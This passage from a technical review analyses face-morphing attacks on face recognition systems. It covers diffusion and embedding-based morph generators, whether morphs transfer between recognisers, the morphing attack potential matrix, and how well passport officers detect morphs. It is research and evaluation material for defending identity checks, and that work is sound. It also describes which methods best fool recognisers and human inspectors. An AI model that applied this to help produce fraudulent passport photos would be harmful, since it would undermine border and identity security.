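*Greedy-DiM* also gives a mathematical argument for why the whole-image search did so much better. It treats every possible picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, and assumes that the best morph is a random point in that space. The probability distribution may favour some regions, but it must give probability zero to any set with no volume. Morph-PIPE considers 21 points, and Greedy-DiM-S, with 100 steps and 21 choices at each, can reach at most 21¹⁰⁰. Both sets have no volume because they are finite, so the probability that either contains the best morph is zero. Greedy-DiM\* searches the whole space, which contains the best morph with probability one.

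This is correct, but it concerns only exact hits. Suppose the best value is a random number between 0 and 1, and a search may try only 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. The search will almost surely miss the best value, but never by more than 0.025. The theorem also applies to anything a computer can save. An image file allows a limited number of values for each pixel, so the set of possible files is finite, and the saved output of Greedy-DiM\* almost surely misses the optimum too.

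An attacker does not need the optimum, because the midpoint usually scores well above the threshold. A small change to a picture changes its embedding only slightly, so pictures close enough to one that clears the threshold also clear it, and the set of such pictures has nonzero volume. Morph-PIPE found such a picture for 454 pairs, with 21 tries per pair. The theorem cannot explain the differences between Morph-PIPE, Greedy-DiM-S and a single unguided blend, because it gives all three the same zero probability of containing the optimum.

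The theorem also depends heavily on its assumption about the distribution. Most points in the space are noise. If a morph has to look like a portrait, the best acceptable picture may lie in a thin region of face-like images that has no volume. The theorem excludes this case from the start.

One of Blasingame and Liu's experiments shows that the number of options is a poor guide to the strength of a search. They gave Greedy-DiM-S infinitely many options by letting it use any blend between the two faces at each step, instead of 21 fixed ones. One more morph succeeded against ArcFace, and one fewer succeeded against each of the other recognisers. The new blends all lay between the old ones. Greedy-DiM\* could move in directions that no blend of the two faces provides, which more plausibly explains its success than the theorem does.

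A second theorem holds that if each step of Greedy-DiM\* finds the locally best solution, that solution is also the best overall. This condition is strong, because a search that met it would find the ideal picture at the first step, whatever noise it started from. In practice, starting from random noise instead of the two contributors' blended noise cut the ArcFace rate from 98.8% to 75.1%. Better optimiser settings also raised the rate from 98.8% to 100%, so the search had not already been finding the optimum.

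In the same experiment, an unguided diffusion method that started from random noise matched both people 3.5% of the time. Guidance from ArcFace raised this to 75.1%, even though the search had lost most of the information that makes DiM work.

### Generators that take a face embedding as input

Recent methods have raised match rates without a separate search for each picture by using generators that take a recogniser's embedding as input to specify whose face to draw. In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) adapted a diffusion model to each contributor, merged the two adapted models, and gave the merged model a blend of the two people's embeddings. They tested the morphs with four recognisers and three live images per person. On the London portraits, StableMorph was slightly less effective than older methods, including landmark blends and MIPGAN. On photographs from the Face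 Recognition Grand Challenge, an older research collection, its effectiveness fell much less than theirs as the number of recognisers a morph had to fool increased.

In *Arc2Morph*, Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) used Arc2Face, a model that generates a realistic face from an ArcFace embedding. Their method blends the two contributors' identity representations and generates one picture, again without adjusting it against a score. They tested it on three commercial recognisers at a false match rate of 0.1%. In a collection based on photographs of 200 real people, 98.7% of the morphs fooled all three systems, compared with 95.9% for the best of seven landmark methods.

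The ranking of methods changed on a collection of synthetic people. Arc2Morph fooled at least one system with 97.6% of its morphs, more than any competitor, but it fooled all three with only 63.6%, compared with 74.0% for the best landmark method. Di Domenico and colleagues point out that pictures of a synthetic person tend to vary more than pictures of a real one, which makes every morph less effective. That explains the general decline, but not why the rate for fooling all three systems fell 35 points for Arc2Morph and 22 for the best landmark method.

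The team also tested the morphs against ten less formal live images of each synthetic person, and 84.3% matched all ten images of both contributors on all three systems. Arc2Face had also generated those live images, so, as the team acknowledges, they probably shared features with the morphs that helped them match. Tests with real people are more informative. Arc2Morph outperformed retouched landmark morphs and other deep-learning methods on a set of six recognisers in two collections from European border-security projects. One collection includes photographs from working gates at Lisbon and Athens airports.

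Arc2Morph still depends on the recogniser, because its generator, Arc2Face, learned during training which faces go with which ArcFace embeddings. That training happens once, whereas a search has to use the recogniser again for each new pair. Neither *StableMorph* nor *Arc2Morph* reports results for Greedy-DiM\*, the strongest search, so it is unclear how this approach compares with it.

Di Domenico and colleagues tested a single pass through Arc2Face, giving it the midpoint of the two ArcFace embeddings, which is the choice that follows from the geometry. On a scale from 0 to 1 that averages success over recognisers and live images, this scored 0.968 for real people and 0.849 for synthetic ones. Blending at a later stage inside the generator scored higher, at 0.984 and 0.886. The researchers suspect that the later representation captures finer detail. Even with the midpoint as input, a generator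 may draw a face whose embedding lies somewhere else. A single pass leaves that error in place, but a guided search would detect it in the score and could correct it.

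## Whether images tuned to one recogniser fool others

A search can raise a recogniser's score by making the picture look more like both people or by finding a pattern that misleads that one network. Testing the picture on a recogniser that the search never used helps to show which happened, because any competent network should score a real resemblance highly, while a pattern that misleads one network will often fail on another. This report calls the recogniser whose score guided the search the known judge, and any recogniser the search didn't use an unseen judge. Papers on morphing call the two cases white-box and black-box.

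Rejection by a recogniser that the morph was not tuned against is more informative than acceptance. If a morph gets a very high score from one recogniser but ArcFace rejects it, the score probably reflected something other than resemblance. Acceptance by ArcFace is harder to interpret, because the picture may resemble both people or the two networks may have the same weakness. Whether a morph fools other recognisers also matters in practice, since an attacker often does not know which one a border gate uses.

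### A decoder that always fooled its own judge

In 2021 Kelly and colleagues tested transfer with their decoder, a network trained to produce a picture that looks like the accomplice but has an embedding close to the midpoint. The decoder receives the midpoint and a separate description of the accomplice's photograph, which covers details such as background and expression that an identity embedding should leave out. The pixel term of its objective is the squared difference between the picture and that photograph, and the embedding term is the angle between the picture's embedding and the midpoint.

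MobileFaceNet, a small recogniser, supplied the embeddings, and VGG16 and ArcFace were the unseen judges. The experiment used morphs of 506 pairs of similar-looking people, none of whom appeared in the training photographs. Each morph was then refined separately for 200 steps by adjusting the embedding fed into the fixed decoder, with the embedding term as the only objective. The table gives double-match rates at a false match rate below 0.1%.

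| Recogniser | Landmark blends | Decoder | Decoder, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet (known) | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 (unseen) | 63.0% | 33.6% | 43.1% |
| ArcFace (unseen) | 85.4% | 47.9% | 61.1% |

The decoder beat ordinary blends by less than three percentage points on the known judge but fell behind them by 29 and 38 points on the unseen judges. Images that score better on those judges may well exist, since the midpoint in ArcFace's embedding space would have matched both people in every pair. The decoder targeted MobileFaceNet's midpoint and often missed ArcFace's.

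The pixel term probably explains much of the gap. It rewards a picture that looks like the accomplice alone, so the decoder has to convey the other person's identity to the recogniser through details less visible than a face. More surprisingly, ArcFace still accepted 47.9% of these morphs. But the pairs were similar to begin with, and the study does not report how often the accomplice's unaltered photograph would have matched the other person, so it is hard to say how much of that rate is due to the decoder.

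Refining the morphs against MobileFaceNet raised the match rates on unseen recognisers by 10 and 13 points, so further optimisation against one recogniser helped fool others for a while. The unseen recognisers' scores had levelled off by 200 steps but did not fall. The team stopped at that point, so it is unknown whether a much longer search would have made the morphs worse.

In *Face Morphing: Fooling a Face Recognition System Is Simple!*, Hörmann, Kong and colleagues (2022) built a simple recogniser into a GAN and tested the resulting morphs on more recent recognisers. These are 92% to 100% accurate on ordinary comparisons, but only 55% to 70% accurate at telling a morph from the people whose faces were blended into it. Even so, a recogniser was particularly vulnerable when the attacker knew it.

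### Drawing a face from the embedding alone

Template inversion reconstructs a face from its embedding alone. Colbois and colleagues trained inversion networks on ordinary portraits, then fed them the optimal morph embedding of two people. One version generates a small image directly, at 112 by 112 pixels. The other converts the embedding into a StyleGAN code, which gives a sharp, realistic portrait. They built both versions for ArcFace and for ElasticFace, so they could test each recogniser on morphs made from its own embeddings and from the other's.

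The double-match rates below are for photographs from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, at a false match rate of 0.1%. A morph succeeded if it matched at least one live image of each person.

| Judge | Inversion method | From the judge's own embeddings | From the other recogniser's embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | direct | 89.9% | 79.7% |
| ElasticFace | direct | 87.8% | 75.1% |
| ArcFace | StyleGAN | 42.8% | 16.5% |
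| ElasticFace | StyleGAN | 28.9% | 28.2% |

Direct inversion lost only 10 to 13 points on an unseen judge, and 5 to 7 on the London portraits. On ArcFace, morphs made from ElasticFace's embeddings beat MIPGAN (79.7% against 73.2%), although MIPGAN uses ArcFace in its search. MIPGAN did slightly better on ElasticFace, which it had not used, than on ArcFace. Some recognisers accept more morphs of every kind, so a fair comparison of known and unseen judges must keep the judge the same and change the guide, as each row of the table does.

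The 2021 decoder may have transferred less well because it had to preserve the accomplice's photograph. Colbois and colleagues describe it as learning to add an imperceptible signal to that photograph, and a signal made for one network may not work on another. A direct inverter has no photograph to preserve, so it has to draw a whole face that fits the embedding. This plausibly puts more of both identities into visible features, which other recognisers also use. However, its pictures are blurry outside the face, which a passport officer might notice.

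The StyleGAN version looks much better but matches far less often and transfers inconsistently. On the London portraits, ElasticFace accepted 41.9% of the morphs made from ArcFace's embeddings but only 37.5% of those made from its own. How faithfully the generator reproduces an identity can therefore matter more than which recogniser's embedding it started from. These experiments involve only two recognisers, which are closely related because ElasticFace modifies ArcFace's training method.

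### Guiding the search with two recognisers

The 2021 paper ended by suggesting that a search could aim for the midpoints of several recognisers at once. Kelly, Nauta and colleagues (2023) tried this with two recognisers in *Worst-Case Morphs using Wasserstein ALI and Improved MIPGAN*. Their system, Wasserstein ALI (WALI), trains a generator together with an encoder that turns photographs into the generator's codes. They then trained it further to produce morphs close to MobileFaceNet's midpoint, and finally adjusted each morph's code separately. This last search used MobileFaceNet either alone or with a second recogniser. When it used both, the objective also included the distance to the second recogniser's midpoint.

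The test used 506 pairs of photographs from 75 pairs of people. The last column gives results for the same search with two recognisers on a StyleGAN generator, which the team calls improved MIPGAN. Asterisks mark known judges.

| Judge | Landmark blends | WALI, MobileFaceNet only | WALI, plus ElasticFace | StyleGAN, both guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 65.7% | 96.8%\* | 96.6%\* | 91.8%\* |
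| ElasticFace | 56.9% | 14.0% | 81.8%\* | 83.0%\* |
| CurricularFace | 45.9% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| ArcFace | 70.7% | 64.6% | 76.2% | 84.5% |
| FaceNet | 36.8% | 37.6% | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| PocketNet | 34.1% | 48.0% | 49.3% | 49.0% |
| VGG16 | 36.4% | 35.4% | 39.4% | 42.1% |
| Dlib | 45.1% | 27.3% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| Commercial system | 99.8% | 71.4% | 94.6% | 98.6% |

When WALI optimised images against MobileFaceNet alone, it beat ordinary blends on only two of the eight unseen recognisers and nearly always failed on CurricularFace. Adding ElasticFace barely reduced its success on MobileFaceNet, and WALI then beat the blends on five of the seven remaining unseen recognisers. The second recogniser penalises images that exploit only the first, and ensembles of reward models are used for the same reason. *DiffAttack* (2026) reports a similar result for single-person impersonation, where images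 optimised against three recognisers also fooled an unseen fourth.

Kelly and colleagues tried six recognisers as the second guide. Each one raised the match rate on every unseen judge, by anywhere from less than one point to 46 points. The largest gains were between ElasticFace and CurricularFace. Adding CurricularFace as a guide raised the match rate on ElasticFace from 14.0% to 60.4%, and adding ElasticFace raised the rate on CurricularFace from 8.6% to 46.6%. Adding ArcFace raised CurricularFace's rate only to 14.8%. Kelly and colleagues note that ElasticFace and CurricularFace are newer and behave differently from the others. They also gave these two more weight in the objective, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the pattern suggests that a second guide helps most against judges that resemble it.

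The London portraits were a harder test, since their lighting and colours differ from those of the photographs WALI learned from. WALI's morphs, guided by MobileFaceNet and ElasticFace, still matched both people 96.7% of the time on MobileFaceNet. The rates were only 7.8% on ArcFace and 3.0% on CurricularFace, neither of which had guided the morphs. Someone who checked only the MobileFaceNet rate would have missed how poorly the morphs did on these two recognisers.

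Correcting the colours raised the two rates on unseen recognisers to 17.0% and 11.0%. The StyleGAN version, with the same two guides, reached 64.6% and 44.3%. Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference to WALI's smaller generator, which has 7.8 million parameters against StyleGAN's 28.3 million.

### Why Greedy-DiM's morphs passed every judge

Greedy-DiM\* seems to contradict these results. It used one ArcFace model for guidance, yet its morphs passed all three separate judges every time. There are several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

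The image generator has the most direct support, because the 2023 study changed the generator but kept the two guides, and transfer improved on six of the seven unseen judges. Greedy-DiM\* starts with a strong advantage because its diffusion model produces morphs that match 90% to 93% of the time before any search, so the search only has to fix the rest. Sarkar and colleagues suggest a similar advantage for landmark blends, which keep the contributors' original pixels.

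A good starting point does not fully explain why these images fool other recognisers. When Blasingame and Liu started from random noise, an unguided diffusion method produced double matches on ElasticFace 2.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for Greedy-DiM\*. The rates on AdaFace were 4.5% and 70.1%. Neither recogniser had guided the search, so most of this gain must have come from information in ArcFace's score that was also valid for the other two.

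Similar training could produce that overlap. The guide and the judges share a network design and receive pictures cropped and scaled in the same way. AdaFace and ElasticFace were trained on the same collection of photographs, and the ArcFace judge was trained on another version of it. The guide was trained on neither version, so shared photographs cannot fully explain the overlap. The WALI results suggest that less closely related judges would be harder to fool, but Blasingame and Liu tested no commercial systems or recognisers with a different design.

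Recognisers may also agree because they organise faces similarly. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020) reported that a linear map can often turn one network's embeddings into another's. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) found that such a conversion reduced recognition performance only slightly, and concluded that different networks' embeddings are approximately linear transformations of one shared space.

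Suppose a matrix A converts the first network's embeddings into the second's. If a morph's embedding in the first network points towards the midpoint of two people's embeddings, z₁ and z₂, then its embedding in the second points towards Az₁ + Az₂, because A(z₁ + z₂) = Az₁ + Az₂. If Az₁ and Az₂ are equally long, this is also the direction of the midpoint in the second network, and the morph should transfer.

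By itself, this argument would wrongly predict good transfer for the 2021 decoder too. The likely reason for the difference is that the evidence for linear maps comes from ordinary photographs. A morph that looks like an ordinary face should fit the same relation, but an image with a hidden signal for one network may not.

One way to test whether attacks transfer between recognisers is to use one recogniser to choose whom to morph, without altering any pixels to suit it. Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, used one recogniser's embeddings to pair similar people of the same sex and ethnicity, with ages at most five years apart. They then made morphs with standard methods and tested them on six recognisers, two of them commercial. With one landmark method, about 70% to 90% of the morphs fooled at least four of the six in at least one attempt,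 compared with 47% for random pairs that met the same demographic conditions. The attacks worked better still when the recogniser that chose the pairs was also the one tested, but much of the benefit transferred to the others. This is what one would expect if different recognisers broadly rate the same people as similar.

The test set also makes Greedy-DiM\* look better than it is. The best landmark program, which uses no guiding score, fooled all three judges with 96.1% of its morphs, so a better search could improve on it by only about four points. In addition, Blasingame and Liu compared optimiser settings using the same three judges and kept the settings that gave 100%, so the judges were not entirely unseen. The effect on the result was small, since with the standard settings only two to six of the 489 morphs had failed on each judge.

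An easy test can explain why the result was 100% rather than, say, 95%, but not the large gains from random noise. A capable generator and closely related recognisers explain those gains better. It is less clear whether the transfer reflects visible resemblance. The film-like grain that Blasingame and Liu noticed may exploit a weakness that related networks share. Kelly and colleagues suspect that WALI's morphs also contain patterns that mislead recognisers, and note that such patterns may not survive printing and scanning. Testing printed morphs would be one way to find out, but neither team did this.

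### The morphing attack potential matrix

A double-match rate covers one recogniser at a time. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) proposed a table that covers several recognisers and several live images together, and the international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 now recommends it. The entry MAP[r, c], in row r and column c, is the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least r attempts each, on at least c recognisers. Rows further down require a morph to match more live images, which the paper calls robustness, and columns further right require it to fool more recognisers, which the paper calls generality.

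Their own example uses 5,748 morphs of 150 people, ten live images of each person taken at a simulated border gate, and four open-source recognisers. Three of its ten rows are enough to show how to read it.

| Attempts matched, out of ten | At least 1 recogniser | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| at least 5 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
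| all 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About one morph in fifteen (6.8%, middle row) matched at least five live images of each contributor on at least two recognisers. In the top row, the success rate falls from 39.6% to 1.3% as the number of recognisers rises from one to four. An attacker who needs a morph that works at whichever gate they face would find very few in this collection.

The printed formula is slightly looser than the verbal definition because it counts the recognisers that accept the first contributor separately from those that accept the second. A morph that matched one contributor only on ArcFace and the other only on Dlib would count as fooling one recogniser, although neither recogniser accepted both contributors. The formula and the definition agree in the last column, where every recogniser has to accept both.

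Weak recognisers also explain much of why the figures are low. Frontex guidelines require a border system to reject fewer than 5% of genuine comparisons. In this test, ArcFace rejected 6.0% and the other three rejected between 27.5% and 31.4%. A recogniser that rejects nearly a third of genuine comparisons will also reject many morphs. Ferrara and colleagues advise using systems of equal, acceptable accuracy.

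In Kessler and colleagues' tests, the choice of recognisers strongly affected the result. They used a weighted average of the matrix, also defined in the standard, which gives more weight to the lower rows and right-hand columns. For pairs chosen with ArcFace, the average over six recognisers was 0.34. It rose to 0.66 for the same morphs when they removed two recognisers that rejected 78% and 32% of genuine comparisons.

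The matrix also does not distinguish the recognisers that guided an optimised morph from those the search never used. If a guiding recogniser is in the table, it can raise the values in the first column without showing any transfer. Kelly and colleagues left the matrix out of their 2023 paper for this reason. They had used different guides for different morphs, so a fair comparison would have required a separate matrix for each choice of guides, each leaving out the recognisers used as guides.

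## Where human judgement and the machine score differ

Many morphs that pass a face recogniser also pass people, including people who check identity documents for a living. Some images optimised to satisfy a recogniser have obvious flaws, but passport officers can't be relied on to stop most morphs by studying each photograph.

A viewer may notice that a picture has been manipulated, or may think it shows someone other than the person presenting it. A recogniser tries to judge only whether it shows that person. Even a flawless picture is useless to a traveller if it looks like someone else, but a slightly odd one may still pass as a good likeness.

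People and recognisers can each be right or wrong about an image, and all four combinations occur. Robertson, Kramer and Burton (*Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, 2017) tested simple blends on student viewers and on a smartphone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, 2022) confirmed that a commercial recogniser accepted their blends, many of them retouched, and then showed the blends to identity-document professionals.

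| Recogniser | People | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| fooled | fooled | Retouched blends | Scores were above the commercial recogniser's threshold, and professionals missed over a third |
| fooled | not fooled | Faces rebuilt directly from an embedding | ArcFace matched 90% to both people, but Colbois and colleagues thought an officer might notice the blur |
| not fooled | fooled | Simple blends | The phone rejected 73% of attempts, but unwarned viewers accepted 68% |
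| not fooled | not fooled | An unaltered photograph of someone else | The phone never accepted one, and viewers accepted 8% |

Only the second row fits the claim that images which fool the machine look wrong to people, and its only evidence of how they look to people is the researchers' own impression. The third row shows that a strict recogniser can be harder to fool than a person. The phone in that row was strict enough to reject its owner in 8% of attempts, and the newer recognisers in earlier sections accept most blends.

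### Visible defects and their causes

Ghosting comes from averaging two photographs that do not line up. Software can align the eyes and mouth, but the hair and the outline of the head still differ, so the average may show a faint second hairline or a shadow around the face. Godage and colleagues also describe double contours around the iris and badly formed lips. These flaws appear in a plain blend even when the attacker has not optimized it against a face recogniser, and the attacker can retouch them.

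Averaging leaves subtler traces too. In *Face morphing attacks: Investigating detection with humans and computers*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) advised viewers of retouched morphs to look for unusually smooth skin and irregular hair texture. The smoothness makes sense because a blemish in one photograph usually falls on clear skin in the other and fades in the average.

Blur outside the face has a different cause. An embedding contains little information about hairstyle, expression or background, so many different pictures would fit it. A network that rebuilds a picture from the embedding alone, and is trained to come close to the original on average, tends to produce a blend of these possibilities. This probably explains why Colbois and colleagues got plausible faces with very blurry surroundings. The blur barely lowers the recogniser's similarity score because the recogniser makes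 little use of anything outside the face.

MIPGAN, which searches a generator's codes, often blurs the edge of the head, and Colbois and colleagues sometimes saw ghostly areas around the hair. The film-like grain in Greedy-DiM\*'s morphs is the visible defect most likely to come directly from optimising a recogniser's score.

### What realism costs in match rate

A generator trained on portraits hides defects because it turns almost any code into a coherent face. It has learned how skin, hair and backgrounds normally look, and it draws them together instead of overlaying photographs, which can leave a second hairline when they are misaligned. However, the generator may be unable to draw the picture that would score best.

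Three of the methods that Colbois and colleagues compared on the same photographs show this drawback. The defect descriptions are theirs, and the double-match rates are for ArcFace, which all three methods used to make the morphs.

| Method | Freedom to change the picture | Visible defects | Double-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding converted to a StyleGAN code | least | none easily noticed | 42.8% |
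| MIPGAN | more | blur and ghosting at the edge of the head | 73.2% |
| Direct inversion | not tied to a portrait generator | heavy blur outside the face | 89.9% |

The first two methods both use StyleGAN as the generator, but with codes of different sizes. The smaller code is one list of 512 numbers that controls every layer. The larger code has a separate list for each layer, so the generator can reproduce a particular face more faithfully but can also combine settings that don't belong together. When the team averaged two people's codes without a guiding score, the double-match rate was 4.3% with the smaller code and 60.1% with the larger one. Much of the match rate lost in exchange for realism in the first row may therefore be due to the small code. Colbois and colleagues expect that using the larger code would raise their method's match rate.

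A realistic morph can also be a poor likeness. The portraits generated from embeddings were convincing, but they looked less like the two contributors than other morphs did, because the generator had to supply the hair, pose and expression. An officer might find nothing wrong with such a picture and still doubt that it showed the applicant.

The trade-off applies to these automatic methods, not to morphing in general. Landmark blends match well without a generator, and a skilled person can clean up the ghosting. The commercial recogniser still accepted the blends after Godage's team retouched them.

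### Accepting a morph as a likeness

Robertson and colleagues asked 28 students to act as passport officers. On each of 49 trials, a student decided whether a photograph of a "traveller" matched the photograph in a passport. The passport photograph showed the same person, a different person or one of five mixtures of the two. The students did not know that some pictures were mixtures. They accepted 68% of the equal mixtures, compared with 91% of genuine photographs and 8% of photographs of someone else.

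These blends were unretouched and had visible shadows, so the result might understate the risk. But the study compared each blend with only one of its two contributors. If that person dominated the picture, the acceptance rate for the other would be lower.

Kramer and colleagues tested both contributors using retouched morphs and live faces. Forty-seven student volunteers approached strangers on a university campus, showed each one a passport-sized photograph and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" Each of the 1,410 strangers saw one volunteer and one picture, which was the volunteer's own photograph, a morph of the volunteer and a similar-looking person, or a photograph of that person.

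| Picture | Accepted as the volunteer | Called a morph after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's own photograph | 83% | 36% |
| Morph | 49% | 64% |
| Photograph of the other person | 16% | 44% |

Acceptance of individual morphs ranged from none to all of the ten people asked. In 19 pairs, both contributors presented the same morph to different strangers, and they were equally successful in only one pair. Counting only the more successful contributor in each pair raises the average acceptance rate from 49% to 62%, which implies about 36% for the less successful one. A morph made from equal parts of two faces therefore often looks more like one of them. The researchers suspect that the more distinctive face dominates, as an earlier study had found, but they had too little data to be sure.

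This imbalance matters less to an attacker if the border gate is automated, because then only the accomplice has to convince a person.

People can perceive more than one identity in a blended face. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics reported in December 2025, in *How Little Information Do We Need to Recognize a Face?*, that participants could identify about half of the original faces in a blend of three, and did better than chance even with a blend of eight. The study tested recognition using three-dimensional face models. It did not test whether people notice the blending. The result supports the view that an ordinary morph resembles its contributors, so a viewer who accepts a morph has not necessarily been careless.

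### Pictures that look like one contributor

Kelly and colleagues' decoder takes the imbalance to its limit, because its pictures are meant to look to people like the accomplice alone. An officer at the passport counter would compare the accomplice with what appears to be the accomplice's portrait, so looking for a second face would not help.

The same property makes these pictures a poor choice wherever a person checks the traveller, because a border guard would be comparing the wanted person with a portrait of somebody else. In the experiments above, people wrongly accepted ordinary photographs of another person 8% of the time on screen and 16% of the time face to face, far less often than they accepted morphs. These figures would apply only if the picture looked to viewers like the accomplice alone, which the team did not test.

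Human judgement and the score differ more clearly on such an image than on a blurry one, because people and the recogniser disagree about who is in the picture even if nothing about it looks manipulated. A test could reveal this disagreement by comparing human and machine answers about identity, but not by asking people to look for defects.

### Whether warnings and training help

After the first experiment, Robertson and colleagues warned 42 new participants about morphs, showed them an example, told them to look for ghost outlines and gave them "morph" as a third possible answer. These participants accepted equal blends as a match 21% of the time, compared with 68% in the first experiment. The drop shows that many of these blends had flaws people could see once they looked for them, although we can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the extra answer.

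Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, tested training more carefully, with blends from the same collection. Eighty visitors to a public workshop looked for morphs in sets of ten pictures, five of which were morphed. They all then read tips about ghosting. Half also practised on 20 pairs of pictures, choosing the morph in each and seeing the right answer, while the other half did an unrelated letter-search task. Everyone then repeated the first test with new pictures. Participants found 48% of the morphs in the first test. In the second, the group with tips alone found 71%, and the group that also practised found 79%. Both groups wrongly flagged 7% of genuine photographs, down from about a quarter.

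Kramer and colleagues repeated this design with retouched morphs. This time, participants did no better after tips and practice than before. During practice they chose the morph in 51% of the pairs, compared with 89% in the 2018 study and the 50% expected from guessing.

Comparing such results requires a measure that people cannot raise by calling everything a morph. Psychologists use sensitivity, written d′, which is z(share of morphs flagged) − z(share of genuine photographs flagged). The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A person who flags 50% of both has a d′ of 0, and one who flags 84% of morphs and 16% of genuine photographs has a d′ of about 2.

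*Can We Detect Face Morphing to Prevent Identity Theft?* (Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid, 2020) also used retouched morphs, with 100 participants in each experiment. The table compares the three studies where participants had no trusted photograph to consult.

| Study | Morphs | d′ without help | d′ with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson, Mungall and colleagues | unretouched | 0.45 and 0.70 (two groups) | 2.29 with tips, 2.62 with tips and practice |
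| Kramer and colleagues, second experiment | retouched | 0.22 | 0.38 with tips |
| Nightingale and colleagues | retouched | 0.21 | 0.53 with tips and feedback |

A d′ of 0.21 corresponds to about 54% correct answers for someone who favours neither response, and 0.53 to about 60%. Help may therefore improve detection slightly even with retouched morphs. Kramer's comparison had only 20 people in each group, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The large gains in the first row came from teaching people to see ghosting, which doesn't help once the ghosting has been removed.

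Kramer's team trained a simple statistical classifier that got 68% right, so the retouched pictures still contained usable traces. People either could not see those traces or did not know what they meant.

### One picture or two

Passport officers sometimes have an earlier photograph of the applicant, and border guards can compare the passport photograph with the traveller. Nightingale and colleagues tested whether a second picture helps people detect morphs, using a control that most studies lack. Viewers saw an original photograph beside a morph and decided whether both showed the same person. In some trials the morph combined two different people, and in others two photographs of the same person. Viewers therefore could not rely on signs of blending and had to judge identity.

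Viewers comparing two pictures had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.68 and a strong tendency to answer "same". Their sensitivity was higher than the 0.21 for single pictures, but the two tasks required different judgements. Directing viewers to the eyes, nose and mouth and giving them feedback reduced the tendency to say "same" but did not improve sensitivity, which was 0.58. When both tasks included feedback, viewers did almost no better with two pictures than with one.

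Godage and colleagues asked people in both tasks whether a picture was a morph, so their comparison is more direct. They recruited 469 people from more than 40 countries whose work involves identity documents or forensic comparison. These people judged 400 pairs of pictures, and 410 of them also judged 180 single pictures. The average scores were 64.1% for pairs and 59.0% for single pictures.

Those headline figures are easy to misread because most of the trials contained a morph. According to the study's list of trials, 384 of the 400 pairs did, as did 120 of the 180 single pictures. The paper defines accuracy as the average of the success rates on morphs and on genuine photographs, but the scores are consistent with the overall percentage of correct answers. If so, someone who called all 180 single pictures morphs would have scored 67%, more than the professionals did. The separate error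 rates for morphs and genuine photographs are more informative.

| Task | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 35–39% | 37% |
| One picture, digital | 38–39% | 45% |
| One picture, printed and scanned | 32% | 60% |

The trusted photograph barely changed the share of morphs that professionals missed. It seems to have helped mainly by reducing false alarms, although the 37% comes from only 16 genuine pairs per person. Printing and scanning made people more suspicious of single pictures, so they caught more morphs and wrongly flagged more genuine photographs.

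Retouching made little difference here. Professionals missed 39% of unretouched digital morphs and 35% of retouched ones when they had two pictures, and between 38% and 39% of both kinds when they had one. This complicates the contrast between the Robertson and Kramer studies. Perhaps the unretouched morphs in the professional study had fewer obvious flaws for retouching to hide.

### Professionals and talented individuals

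Experience with faces or documents only weakly predicts who will detect a morph. Kramer's paper describes an experiment by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni in which border guards did no better than university students and employees. In Godage's study, professionals outscored 103 students on pairs of pictures, by 64.1% to 56.9%, but years of training in facial comparison made no significant difference. Specialists who compare faces by hand did best, averaging 72.6% on pairs and 64.6% on single pictures. The results table lists the same scores, 64.66% and 55.17%, for border guards and a miscellaneous group, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

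Experience with morphing itself may be more useful. In a test of 36 observers in *3D Face Morphing Attacks* (2022), those with advanced experience of morphing were the most accurate, while those with basic experience did no better than those with none.

Individuals differ far more than professions do. The professionals' scores on pairs ranged from 19.75% to 99.5%. Calling everything a morph would have scored 96%, so at least one person could tell nearly every morph from nearly every genuine photograph. On single pictures, nobody scored above 85%. In the 2017 study, individual students who had been warned identified between 14% and 100% of equal blends as morphs.

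Employers could try to recruit people with this talent, but ordinary face-matching tests would not identify them well. In the 2017 study, students who were good at seeing that two photographs showed different people also tended to spot morphs, but the correlation was only 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in how well they spotted them. In the 2018 study, the correlation was 0.40 among people who had received only tips and was not statistically significant among those who had also practised. Practice had helped only the weaker half of the participants.

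Godage and colleagues found that average scores on pairs rose from 57.5% in the first hundred pairs to 69.5% in the fourth hundred, and took this as a sign that training on examples would work. But the platform showed participants their scores, and nearly every pair contained a morph, so they could have improved by answering "morph" more often. The same faces also recurred in different versions. Scores on single pictures showed no comparable rise.

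An officer at work has a harder task than these participants, because morphs are rare and nobody warns the officer about them. A false alarm rate of 37% is far above the 2% limit that most of the Frontex delegates favoured. To meet that limit, officers would have to flag far fewer pictures, and would miss more morphs. The campus experiment gives an idea of how many they might miss. Before mentioning morphs, Kramer and colleagues asked each stranger whether there was any reason to refuse the picture as identification. Only 15 of the 470 people holding a morph, about 3%, said it looked computer-made or digitally altered, as did 3 of the 940 holding a genuine photograph. Another 14 people with morphs said only that the face or hair looked strange.

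Visual inspection can therefore catch images from searches that leave heavy blur or ghosting, but it protects little against a well-made blend and even less against a picture designed to look like the applicant alone.

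## Detecting a morph from a single photograph

A passport office handling a first application often has only the applicant's photograph to examine. Single-image detection software (S-MAD) judges from that photograph alone whether it is a morph. It can measure traces too faint for people to see, and the best detectors now find nearly all morphs of the kinds they were trained on. But they generalize poorly, and an attacker can use a method that the detector's developers had no examples of.

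### What a detector can measure

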